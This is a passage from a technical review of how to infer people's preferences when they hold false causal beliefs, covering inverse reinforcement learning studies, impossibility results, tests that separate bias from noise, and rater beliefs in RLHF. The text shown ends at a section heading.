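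The program needs to observe a user on more than one task to infer what they believe their actions do. With only one task, it could explain the user's behaviour by supposing they believe that every action leads to the best possible result. Even if that explanation is ruled out, one goal reveals only part of a belief. If actions can lead to X, Y or Z, watching someone pursue X shows how they think the actions differ in their chance of producing X, but not how they think the remaining probability divides between Y and Z. The program can learn that from a task in which they pursue Y. All the tasks share one set of internal dynamics, so a belief that explains the user's behaviour on only one task will fit their behaviour on the others badly.

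Another version restricts the possible beliefs. The user may be wrong about which action has which effect, but each effect they expect must be one that some real action could produce. This suits a user who thinks A does what B does, and vice versa.

In one simulation, a user navigated a grid of 49 squares with four direction keys whose effects they had mixed up. The program learned the user's beliefs more accurately with data from more tasks. The beliefs were also much easier to learn when the user mixed up the keys in the same way on every square than when the confusion varied between squares. Coherent error therefore helps this method, although it misleads a noisy-oracle model. Clara's single belief about warmth would be easier to learn than Boris's ten unrelated pieces of misinformation, because every task she attempts is evidence about the same belief.

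Reddy and colleagues then used the learned beliefs to infer unknown rewards from the behaviour of simulated users with mixed-up keys. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed, but the same algorithm recovered accurate rewards once it used the learned beliefs. Estimating rewards and beliefs together, with a variant of the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016), did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach. Reddy and colleagues relate the difficulty of joint estimation to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone does not reveal both a person's preferences and how they depart from rationality.

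### The Lunar Lander study

An assistant that knows what a user believes can help without knowing the user's goals. When the user chooses an action, the assistant works out what they expect to happen and performs the action that would actually come closest to producing it. If the user with reversed beliefs chooses A, expecting an 80 percent chance of X, the assistant performs B instead, which raises the chance of X from 23 to 77 percent.

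Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine tasks with known goals. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. The program represented possible beliefs as 100 random settings of the game's physics, such as engine power and game speed.

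Unassisted players flew as if they underestimated gravity and often crashed. According to the program, their actions would have made more sense in a slower game, where forces are weaker. With assistance, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less, and both differences were highly significant. The lander's average speed fell by 30 percent, and the rate at which players switched between actions rose from 18 to 84 per minute. Players also rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

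| Statement | Average without assistance | Average with assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last two rows fit the idea that assistance brought the results closer to what players expected. Players felt that the game carried out their intended actions much more often, even though the assistant was replacing some of those actions. The change in the row above those two was not statistically significant.

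This is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence that it works by correcting false beliefs. The study compared assisted play only with unassisted play. A slower, steadier lander would also help people who understood the physics but couldn't react in time, and their slow reactions might lead the program to infer that they believed the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to calculate with.

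The assistant used a model trained on pooled data from earlier participants, and models trained afterwards on each person's own play were the same as the pooled one. So the players mostly shared the same errors. Averaging across players doesn't remove a shared error, but because the error was shared, the assistant could help a new player before it had any data on their play.

### How accurate the model of the user must be

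No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated users with several biases, including false beliefs about their actions. Users with an "illusion of control", for example, think outcomes are more predictable than they are. The researchers scored the learner by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the user's true reward, so lower is better.

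They found that assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference much more than the biases themselves did, and could be worse than ignoring the user's behaviour. The example with A and B shows how this can happen. A learner that starts at even odds between the two goals has a log loss of 0.69. Suppose it then sees one choice by a user with reversed beliefs. Modelling the reversal lowers its average loss to 0.19, the same as for a user with correct beliefs. Assuming that the user's beliefs are correct raises it to 2.9.

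Biased users can be more informative than rational ones if the learner models them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic similarly whichever reward they had, so the learner could infer almost nothing about the reward from one drive. Short-sighted drivers behaved differently depending on how much they cared about speed, and one drive provided about half of the information needed to identify the reward.

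Chan and colleagues also found that knowing only the type of bias often gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. If the learner correctly modelled the user as having A and B the wrong way round, but set the user's believed chances at 70 and 30 percent instead of 80 and 20, it would infer a preference of 1.5 for X, which is too strong but in the right direction.

Optimism, one of the biases they simulated, would cause trouble for inverse soft Q-learning. Their simulated optimists overestimate the chance of whatever outcome they want. A moderate optimist who wants X might think action A yields X 40 percent of the time, but would put that chance at 8 percent if they wanted Y. The method therefore has no single set of internal dynamics to learn on one task and apply to another.

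*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although its first theorem is pessimistic. The theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the force on a lever. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible user whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's but whose reward is very different from the one the learner infers. The proof constructs this user by making them slightly more likely to choose actions within tiny ranges around exactly those the learner happened to observe. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a user unlikely in practice.

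Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward. Write θ for the unknown numbers in the reward function. The assumption is that for some c > 0, for every action and for any two rewards θ and θ′,

log P(a | s; θ′) ≤ log P(a | s; θ) + slope at θ × (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)(θ′ − θ)²

In other words, the graph of log-probability against θ always curves downward by at least a certain amount, so as θ rises, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. This is natural for simple choices, but it fails in a small navigation problem from Hong and colleagues, where going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6.

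If the assumption holds, then on average

(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's predicted choices from the user's real ones, both calculated with the true reward. For a large sample, the true reward fits the choices worse than the inferred reward by at most this divergence, because no reward fits better than the user's real probabilities. The inferred reward is the best-fitting one, and by the curvature assumption, a reward at distance d from it fits worse by at least cd²/2. So if the true reward is at distance d, cd²/2 is at most the divergence.

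The example with A and B satisfies the assumption. Let θ be the preference for X over Y, between −1 and 1. The divergence is 2.7 and c is 0.41, so by the theorem the squared error is at most 13. The actual squared error is 4, because the inferred θ is −1 and the true θ is 1. This is within the bound, but it is also the largest squared error possible in this range, so the bound rules nothing out.

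The bound is more useful for smaller mistakes. It guarantees that the learner will get the direction of the preference right if the divergence is below 0.2. In this example, that means the user must believe that B is better than A by at least 24 points, when the true figure is 60. (In fact, any belief that B is better would be enough.)

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence by the size of the user's false beliefs:

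divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here Δ is the largest total difference, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities the user expects and those the learner assumes. The bound implies that a small enough error in beliefs causes only a small error in the reward, but the constant can be very large. In their grid experiments γ is 0.98, so dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the bound by 2,500.

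Their experiments were more encouraging than these constants suggest. Simulated users underestimated how often they would slip in a grid or misjudged the power of a lander's thrusters, and small differences between the model and the user led to small errors in the reward. But these users understood what each action did and were wrong only about how reliably or strongly it worked.

They also trained a program to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander and treated it as the true user. As they moved the learner's model gradually from near-optimal play towards the imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell. This doesn't guarantee that every partial improvement helps. In the example with A and B, suppose the learner's model is a blend that gives 40 percent weight to reversed beliefs and 60 percent to correct ones. The best-fitting preference is still −1, exactly as wrong as before. It changes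 to +1 only when the weight on reversed beliefs passes 50 percent. (The blended model isn't log-concave, so the theorem no longer applies.)

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Chan and colleagues show that large errors in the model can be very harmful, and Hong and colleagues show that small ones usually aren't. A belief that gets the direction of an effect wrong is a large error, even if it is the user's only mistake.

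### Recent methods

Later research has extended the theory without removing this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a method with the wrong model of behaviour still produces a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the person's own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for mistaken experts, provided that some reward close to their real one explains their behaviour. The learned reward then works about as well in new environments as the expert does. A user with a slightly wrong β meets this condition, because the error only rescales the reward. The user with reversed beliefs doesn't, because the reward that explains their behaviour is as far as possible from their real one.

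In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a program to predict rewards from behaviour without modelling the user. The training data are examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. If most people who choose A in these examples want X, the program will learn to infer X from A without a model of their confusion. The method came close to the best possible score on an earlier test of reward inference from suboptimal behaviour, and it also worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations.

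The method works only if new users resemble those in the training data and their true rewards are known. If only 10 percent of the training users have A and B the wrong way round and the two goals are equally common, the program will predict that anyone who chooses A wants Y. True rewards are also hard to get, because researchers who infer people's rewards, or ask about them, may get them wrong and never find out. This is partly why Chan and colleagues used simulated users.

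*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with users who overlook some features of a task. The robot asks the user for new demonstrations made while paying attention to those features, and the learner gives each feature its own β, low for the original demonstrations and high for the new ones. This makes sense if the user was distracted, but a user who pays full attention to X and wrongly believes that A produces it will choose A in the new demonstrations too. The higher β then makes the learner treat those choices as more reliable evidence.

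Laidlaw and Russell (2021) found in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that uncertainty can make preferences easier to identify, even when people don't decide optimally. For example, if a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20 percent, the doctor must consider a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A learner can find this threshold only by observing decisions in uncertain cases. But a doctor who overrates the treatment will treat at a lower chance of illness, and a learner that doesn't account for this will overestimate how bad the doctor considers a missed illness.

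### Users who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that the user's beliefs stay the same. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study users who are still learning how rewarding their actions are. The observer sees what the user does but not the rewards they receive.

What the observer can infer depends on how the user learns. A "no-regret" learner, for example, earns an average reward that approaches that of the best fixed choice. The observer can do nearly as well as this user by copying their previous action, but can't learn how much the user values the alternatives. If someone always chooses the same remedy, they may think the others are useless or just as good, and seeing them repeat the choice won't show which.

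A Boltzmann-rational user reveals more because they sometimes choose actions they consider worse, and do so more often when the difference in estimated value is small. The observer can therefore estimate each action's value from how often the user chose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this estimate shrinks towards zero as the observer sees more choices, as long as the average error in the user's own estimates does too. A stronger guarantee for these users, which would cover the observer's predictions of their eventual choices, remains a conjecture.

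Suppose the user with reversed beliefs discovers the mistake after 100 choices, but the observer assumes the user's beliefs were correct throughout and includes every choice in its estimate.

| Choices observed | Share of A | Inferred preference for X |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | −1.00 |
| 200 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 14% | +0.61 |
| 10,000 | 6% | +0.94 |

The observer eventually reaches nearly the right answer, but it needs as many correct choices as mistaken ones just to get back to zero. An observer that gave less weight to early choices would recover sooner.

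If the user never discovers the mistake, the inferred preference stays at −1 however long the observer watches. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the user's estimates converge to the truth. People's causal beliefs often don't converge to the truth. For example, people still overrate a useless drug after seeing hundreds of patients.

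## Tests that separate false beliefs from noise and from preferences

Someone who keeps taking a useless remedy may believe it works, may be choosing carelessly, or may just like the taste. A learner can't tell which from a record of their choices alone, however long it is. The learner also needs either an assumption about people or a test whose result would differ in each case.

### What behaviour alone cannot show

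Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's false beliefs, biases and limitations. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation still has to work out which planner and which reward function produce that behaviour.

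The behaviour doesn't rule out any reward, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and always act in the observed way. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because such a planner can match their behaviour there too. If an assistant has to act anyway, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

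An obvious reply is that scientists prefer simple explanations, and a planner that ignores what the person wants seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
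- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always does the opposite of what they want.

Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to a program that describes the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. Similarly, if the data fit a person who wants to recover and tries to, they also fit a person who wants to stay ill and always acts against their own wishes. The second description is longer only by a couple of minus signs. The user who had actions A and B the wrong way round was a less extreme case.

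These results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the absurd ones. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how far an anchor moves the price of chocolate and how far it moves the price of wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and their assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The conjecture seems plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because the version with reversed signs is enough to mislead an assistant even if the true explanation is fairly simple.

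In one of their examples, Alice holds a full house at poker, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have that hand, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may be going by the odds, expecting to win and wanting the money, or she may be going by Bob's confidence, expecting to lose and perhaps calling to please him. The same action can follow from opposite beliefs and opposite goals. Knowing how she reached the decision would help an observer only if the observer knew what each step in her reasoning meant.

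Economists who estimate preferences from choices have the same difficulty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how both economics and machine learning usually avoid it by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Economists often also assume that choices look random only because people know things that the observer doesn't. On that view, some of what a noisy-oracle model treats as error is a sensible response to private information.

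### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs some assumptions about people that observation can't supply. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner can infer from weak assumptions. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that treats errors as random can't determine whether the student underestimated the work. A learner that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasure, it may infer that they enjoy writing late into the night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so the student can write it again.

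Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who always acts against their own wishes also plans consistently. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to rational or that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

The study simulated twelve kinds of people moving around a grid, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without random error. A neural network learned each kind's planner, and the learner then inferred the rewards. An assistant that planned with the inferred rewards obtained 90 percent of the maximum on average when the learner had tasks with known goals, and 86 percent when the network started out imitating a rational planner. When the network imitated a fixed model instead, the assistant obtained 80 percent with Boltzmann rationality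 and 67 percent with perfect rationality. With neither known goals nor a rational starting point, it obtained about 3 percent, consistent with the impossibility result.

Shah and colleagues were disappointed that using a neural network as the planner worsened results. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner obtained 98 percent and the learned ones about 87. But when the same person made random errors, the exact planner obtained only 9 percent, while a learned one obtained 91. The better approach therefore depends on how well the exact model fits the person.

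The assumptions of near-rationality and known goals differ most when a person has an effect backwards, but none of the simulated people did. Assuming near-rationality makes it harder to identify a user who wants X but has A and B reversed, because the same choices look more rational if the user wants Y and understands the actions. Tasks with known goals, which inverse soft Q-learning also relies on, don't have this weakness.

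### A biased user in one world, an unbiased user in another

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in the preprint *From Observation to Intervention* whether an observer could at least tell that a user is biased. In their setup, the user repeatedly chooses between options that each have a fixed probability of success, and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

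The user keeps a tally of successes and failures for each option. An option with 5 successes and 1 failure has an expected success rate of 5/6, and each new result adds 1 to the matching count. In each round, the user draws a random success rate for each option, favoring rates that fit its tally, and picks the option with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, leads people to try uncertain options early and switch less often later on.

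The simplest bias in the preprint is a static distortion. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v, whatever they believed beforehand. An option with true success rate μ then seems to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose two remedies have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.7.

| Distortion | First remedy seems to succeed | Second remedy seems to succeed |
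|---|---|---|
| None (u = 1, v = 0) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| u = 0.9, v = 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| u = 0.3, v = 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The distortion multiplies the true gap by u − v, as you can see by subtracting one perceived rate from the other. If u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, a 20-point gap shrinks to 12 points, but the user still tends to settle on the better remedy. If the two values are swapped, the gap becomes −12 points and the user tends to settle on the worse remedy.

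Biechy and colleagues prove that the biased user's choices have the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user in a world where the true success rates are ν. Both users start with the same tallies, so their first choices have the same probabilities. For any given option, both record a success with the same probability, so their tallies and choices also have the same probabilities in every later round. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance the user is biased will therefore still think so after a million choices.

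In simulations of up to 800 rounds, two trained classifiers and the best possible decision rule all identified the biased users with about 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy was also about 50 percent in a case where the distortion reversed the order of the options.

The theorem assumes that the observer doesn't know the true success rates. If a trial had shown that the second remedy works better, a user's choice to settle on the first would reveal either a distortion or some other reason for preferring it. In the simulations, an observer who could see the results learned which users were biased.

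### The confirmation trap

Unlike a static distortion, confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes, because people discount evidence against their beliefs. Biechy and colleagues cite experiments on repeated choice in which people learned more from positive feedback than from negative. A moderate bias of this kind inflates estimates, but they still respond to new evidence. For example, if someone's estimate moves twice as far after a success as after an equally surprising failure, an option that works half the time will eventually seem to work two thirds of the time.

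The preprint models a much stronger bias. The user perceives every success correctly, but the more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. When they are nearly certain, they register at most a fraction C(1 − confidence)^p of its failures, where p is greater than 1. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user has a positive probability of choosing an inferior option forever.

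This can happen because the chance of leaving falls fast enough. If the chance were 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the user would have a 50 percent chance of never leaving, but if it were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they would be certain to leave eventually. Under this bias, the chance falls fast enough for the user to possibly never leave, as long as they didn't start out thinking that a rival option might be almost perfect (formally, each rival's tally must start with more than 1 failure). Without the bias, a user with the same starting beliefs would eventually settle on the best option.

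In one simulation, the options had success rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and users started out favouring the first. Over 1,000 rounds, biased users fell short of the best option by 17 times as much as unbiased users, and 46 percent of the biased users got stuck on the first option. But the simulated bias was severe, since users started out two thirds confident in the first option and already perceived 89 percent of its failures as successes.

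### Forcing failures

An observer can detect the bias that traps this user by making the chosen option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on the option, while the biased user will perceive the failures as successes and keep choosing it.

In the main test, the user starts with a tally of 5 successes and 1 failure for the option. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user has counted 5 successes and 17 failures, so they expect the option to succeed 23 percent of the time, less than the 33 and 38 percent they expect from the other options. A biased user has typically counted 21 successes and 1 failure, so they expect success 95 percent of the time. Observing whether the user chooses the option again then identifies the bias with 95 percent accuracy. The theorem guarantees this accuracy only after 260 forced failures, far more than the 16 used here.

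This version also forces the user to keep choosing the option. In a gentler version, the observer makes the option fail only when the user picks it freely. That takes 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experiences only about 10 forced failures because they soon stop picking the option.

The result is less useful than it sounds because the biased user in the main test is an extreme case. The formula implies that this user initially registers about one failure in 3,600. Both versions also worked for a user who registers one failure in 12. For a user who registers one in nine, the forced version reached the same accuracy in 24 rounds, but the gentler version hadn't reached it after 600. People with a moderate confirmation bias would probably be much harder to identify.

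The test also assumes that both kinds of user start with the same tally. An unbiased user with a lot of experience, represented by a tally of 50 successes and 10 failures, would still expect success 66 percent of the time after 16 forced failures, and would keep choosing the option. Someone who takes a remedy because they like the taste would also keep choosing it. Well-founded confidence and an unrelated preference can therefore both look like bias on this test.

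The test can miss a static distortion entirely. If v is zero, the user may overlook some successes but perceives every failure correctly, so a forced failure affects them exactly as it would an unbiased user. If v is 0.3, the user perceives about 5 of the 16 forced failures as successes and ends up expecting success about 45 percent of the time instead of 23 percent. That difference is detectable in principle, but the theorem doesn't give the number of rounds needed to detect it.

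Biechy and colleagues also used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the observer. Its accuracy was between 49 and 51 percent when it saw only the choices. When it also saw which outcomes the observer had forced, its accuracy rose to 68 percent with forced choices and 55 percent with the gentler version. Its confidence scores were more informative than its verdicts. In the best case, it gave a randomly chosen biased user a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased one 92 percent of the time, so it ranked users well but used a poor threshold for classifying them as biased.

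The same model also simulated the user. After reading a history that made it confident in an option, it reported up to 35 percent of failures as successes but reported every success correctly. This error resembles the bias assumed in the main simulations but is far weaker, and the result isn't evidence about people.

The preprint leaves open the theoretical questions of whether choices alone can reveal a confirmation bias and which interventions would reveal a static distortion when v is above zero. It also notes that real choices can reflect habits, attitudes to risk or changing goals, and that identifying a bias doesn't correct it.

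This test is hard to use in practice because sixteen failures in a row would frustrate most people and might make them lose trust in the assistant. If the test involved a remedy, the observer would have to make a treatment fail or lie about the result. Biechy and colleagues want a strict ban on invented outcomes, and recommend low-stakes tests with the user's consent and counter-evidence that the user can verify.

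### Five tests that need no false results

An assistant or a researcher can also ask questions. Clara, who believes that warmth cures colds, would pass several of the usual checks.

| Test | What it can detect | Would a coherent false believer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question | Random error | Yes |
| Randomising anchors and question order | Errors caused by the way someone asks | Yes |
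| Questions with known answers | Poor calibration, and false beliefs that affect those answers | Yes, unless the questions involve the false belief |
| Conditional-independence questions | A graph with the wrong independences | No, unless the false graph is Markov equivalent to the true one |
| Predicting the result of an intervention | A false belief about that effect | No |

To measure noise, researchers can ask people the same questions twice. Half the average squared difference between their first and second answers estimates the variance of the noise. For the three judges of home remedies, this gives 120 for Anna, whose errors are random, and zero for Boris and Clara, as it would for an expert who was always right. The two rounds should be weeks apart, so that people are less likely to repeat an answer from memory.

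Randomised anchors measure how far a starting value moves the answers. Half the participants first consider whether the effect is more or less than 60 points, say, and the other half whether it is more or less than 20. Dividing the difference between the groups' average answers by 40 gives the anchor's weight w, and rearranging the earlier formula removes its influence:

own estimate = (judgment − w × anchor) / (1 − w)

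If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20, the difference between two groups of 60 people has a standard error of about 4 points. A weight of 0.3 would produce a 12-point difference, which should be clear, but the weight of 0.14 implied by the Bologna replication would produce only 6 points and might go unnoticed. Randomising the order of questions works the same way. Clara passes if anchors move her answers no more than anyone else's, and the correction then recovers her false belief more precisely.

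Cooke's method for weighting experts, also called the classical model, is based on questions with known answers. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their field whose true values the organisers know. For each question, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. Aspinall (2013), in *expert elicitation procedure*, describes the calibration score as a test of the hypothesis that the expert is well calibrated. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

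For example, suppose an expert answers ten calibration questions. If the truth always falls inside the expert's range, five times on each side of the median, the calibration score is 0.55. If it falls outside four times, twice at each end, the score is 0.10. A second score is higher for narrow ranges, which are more informative, and the two scores together determine the expert's weight.

Clara's weight would depend on the questions. If they were about the ten useless home remedies, and she gave ranges of 5 to 15 points for the warming ones and −15 to −5 for the cooling ones, the true effect, zero, would fall outside every range, and her score would be below one in a billion. But if the questions were about how long colds last or how they spread, she might do well and receive full weight for her mistaken beliefs about remedies.

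The calibration questions therefore have to involve the suspected belief. A few such questions are enough to expose a coherent error, because one belief determines all the answers. They would also have corrected the earlier example in which three people who believed in warmth outvoted two who were right. However, known answers to causal questions are hard to get, because they usually require randomised trials. Even without that problem, the method is fairly demanding, according to Hanea and Nane in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

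Conditional-independence questions test a person's causal graph rather than their conclusion. Dora, who thinks that diet improves health only through a blood marker, should say that dieters and non-dieters with a normal marker are equally healthy, when the true difference is −50 points. An error of about 10 points would mean little, because people often violate the Markov condition by that much even when their graph is right. But an answer near zero is good evidence that her graph is false.

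In the cold remedy case, the false graph and the true one imply the same independences, so the tester has to ask about people whose colds started out equally bad. Someone with the true graph will say that those who took the remedy recovered no more often than the others, while someone who believes in the remedy will say they recovered more often.

The most direct test is to have people predict the result of an intervention and then to run it. Someone who believes in the remedy because of the 36-point gap between users and non-users should predict a similar gap in a trial. If about 60 percent of people recover, a trial with 100 people in each group has a standard error of 7 points, which is small enough to refute that prediction. Refuting Clara's 10-point estimate for hot tea would take about 400 people in each group. People should commit to a number beforehand, because participants in Ng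 and colleagues' study explained away a disappointing result by supposing that the untreated patients had been healthier.

Predictions also help to separate beliefs from preferences. If people earn money for accuracy, we know their goal, so a wrong prediction reveals a wrong belief. Someone who predicts that the remedy will do nothing, and buys it anyway, must have another reason for buying it. This reasoning assumes that people want the money. Armstrong and Mindermann would say that behaviour can't prove that assumption, but it is fairly safe.

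### A protocol for one causal question

The tests can interfere with each other. An anchor of 60 points may still influence someone when a later question mentions 20, as happened in the experiment with three anchors. Comparing one person's answers under both anchors would then underestimate the anchor's weight.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) analyses this problem in trials of software that advises judges. In a Wisconsin trial, one judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. The analysis assumed that a score in one case didn't affect decisions in the next. Raji and Liu suggest that judges may follow scores more readily when they see them more often. Suppose a judge who disagrees with a score follows it 20 percent of the time, plus 0.6 times the share of cases that come with one. If following every score would raise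 the detention rate by 30 percentage points, always showing the judge scores will raise it by 24 points. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases will follow only half of the scores they disagree with, so the trial will show an effect of 15 points.

If judges instead tire of warnings, the same design overestimates the effect. Shuffling the order of the cases may not reveal the problem, because it leaves the share of cases with scores unchanged. Raji and Liu's evidence comes from a model and simulations, so it doesn't show that real judges behave this way. But their remedy, randomising by person as well as by case, takes little effort in a questionnaire study. It needs many participants, because with only two, any difference between the conditions could come from differences between the people.

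For the question of whether a herbal remedy helps people get over a cold, a test could run as follows.

1. State the question as an intervention: "If a coin flip decided who took the remedy, how many more people in every 100 would recover within a week?"
2. Recruit at least 120 people and randomly assign each person, not each question, to an anchor of 20 or 60. Keep to that anchor throughout, and randomise the order of the other questions by person too.
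3. Ask for an estimate and a 90 percent range, and pay for accuracy. Ask separately whether the person would take the remedy, and why.
4. Ask several questions with known answers from trials of similar remedies, and one about people whose colds started out equally bad.
5. Repeat the main question three weeks later.
6. Run the trial, or use one whose result the participants haven't seen, and compare it with their predictions.

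The analysis should treat each person, rather than each answer, as an independent observation, because one person's errors can be correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, ten answers from one person carry less information than two independent answers.

Suppose the averages are 43 points in the group with the high anchor and 31 in the other, and the trial finds no effect. The anchor's weight is 12/40, or 0.3, and both groups' own estimates come to about 36 points. Averaging the two groups would have given 37, so the anchors account for almost none of the shared error. The 36 points match the gap between users and non-users in the population, which suggests that people overlooked how bad the colds were at the start. If that is right, most of them will also have said in step 4 that the remedy helps people whose colds started out equally bad.

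## False causal beliefs in the preference data that trains language models

In the tests above, people state what they think a remedy does. In RLHF, raters only say which of two outputs is better. The laboratory fits a reward model to their choices and trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a user asks how to get over a cold. One answer recommends an extra blanket, and the other says only time will help. A rater's choice between them depends partly on what the rater expects a blanket to do. Clara thinks it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of recovery. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1 per point, she prefers the blanket answer 73 percent of the time. Her label doesn't include her reason, so the reward model learns that recommending blankets is good.

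Raters can also be wrong about the language model. They may think that a program it wrote works when it doesn't, or expect it to finish a task it can't do. These errors and Clara's need different remedies. Letting raters inspect everything the model did would correct mistakes about what it did, but Clara could read every word of the blanket answer and still expect the blanket to work. Most research so far concerns beliefs about the model.

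### What raters think the model can do

Whether a step is good often depends on what comes after it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road. If training then produces an imperfect driver that favours cliff roads, it will sometimes drive off the cliff.

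Dandekar and colleagues propose a belief-based preference model:

P(prefer path 1) = exp(αA₁) / (exp(αA₁) + exp(αA₂))

Here α plays the role of β. A₁ and A₂ are the total advantages of the actions on each path, meaning how much better they are than what the agent would do on average if it behaved as the rater imagines. The ideal belief is the one whose labels for the available comparisons produce the best agent after training. That agent may be far from perfect, so raters shouldn't always assume that the agent will perform perfectly.

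Dandekar and colleagues prove that if a rater's estimate of one action's value in one situation differs from the ideal by δ, the trained agent's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.98, the bound is 50 times δ. The theorem assumes noiseless preferences and an agent that learns a separate action for each situation, so it doesn't apply directly to language models.

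They also ran a simulation in which an agent crossed a grid with cliffs and sometimes moved at random. The simulated rater had a belief about how often the agent moved at random. The table gives the average return after training.

| Random moves the rater expects | Agent moves at random 0% of the time | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
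| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. For the two clumsiest agents, it was only 0.4 and 1.1 points better than assuming perfect performance. But underestimating the perfect agent worsened the result by at least 4 points.

Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants. Some first watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, some watched one of it crashing, and some watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. Each pair showed one faster and one more cautious drive. After exclusions, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

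The crash video may have reminded people of danger in general instead of changing what they believed about this car. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants, right after the video, which skills the car should learn. People who had seen the crash expressed more concern about the car's driving in their comments, which supports the interpretation that the video changed their beliefs about the car but doesn't prove it.

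### Raters who see only part of what happened

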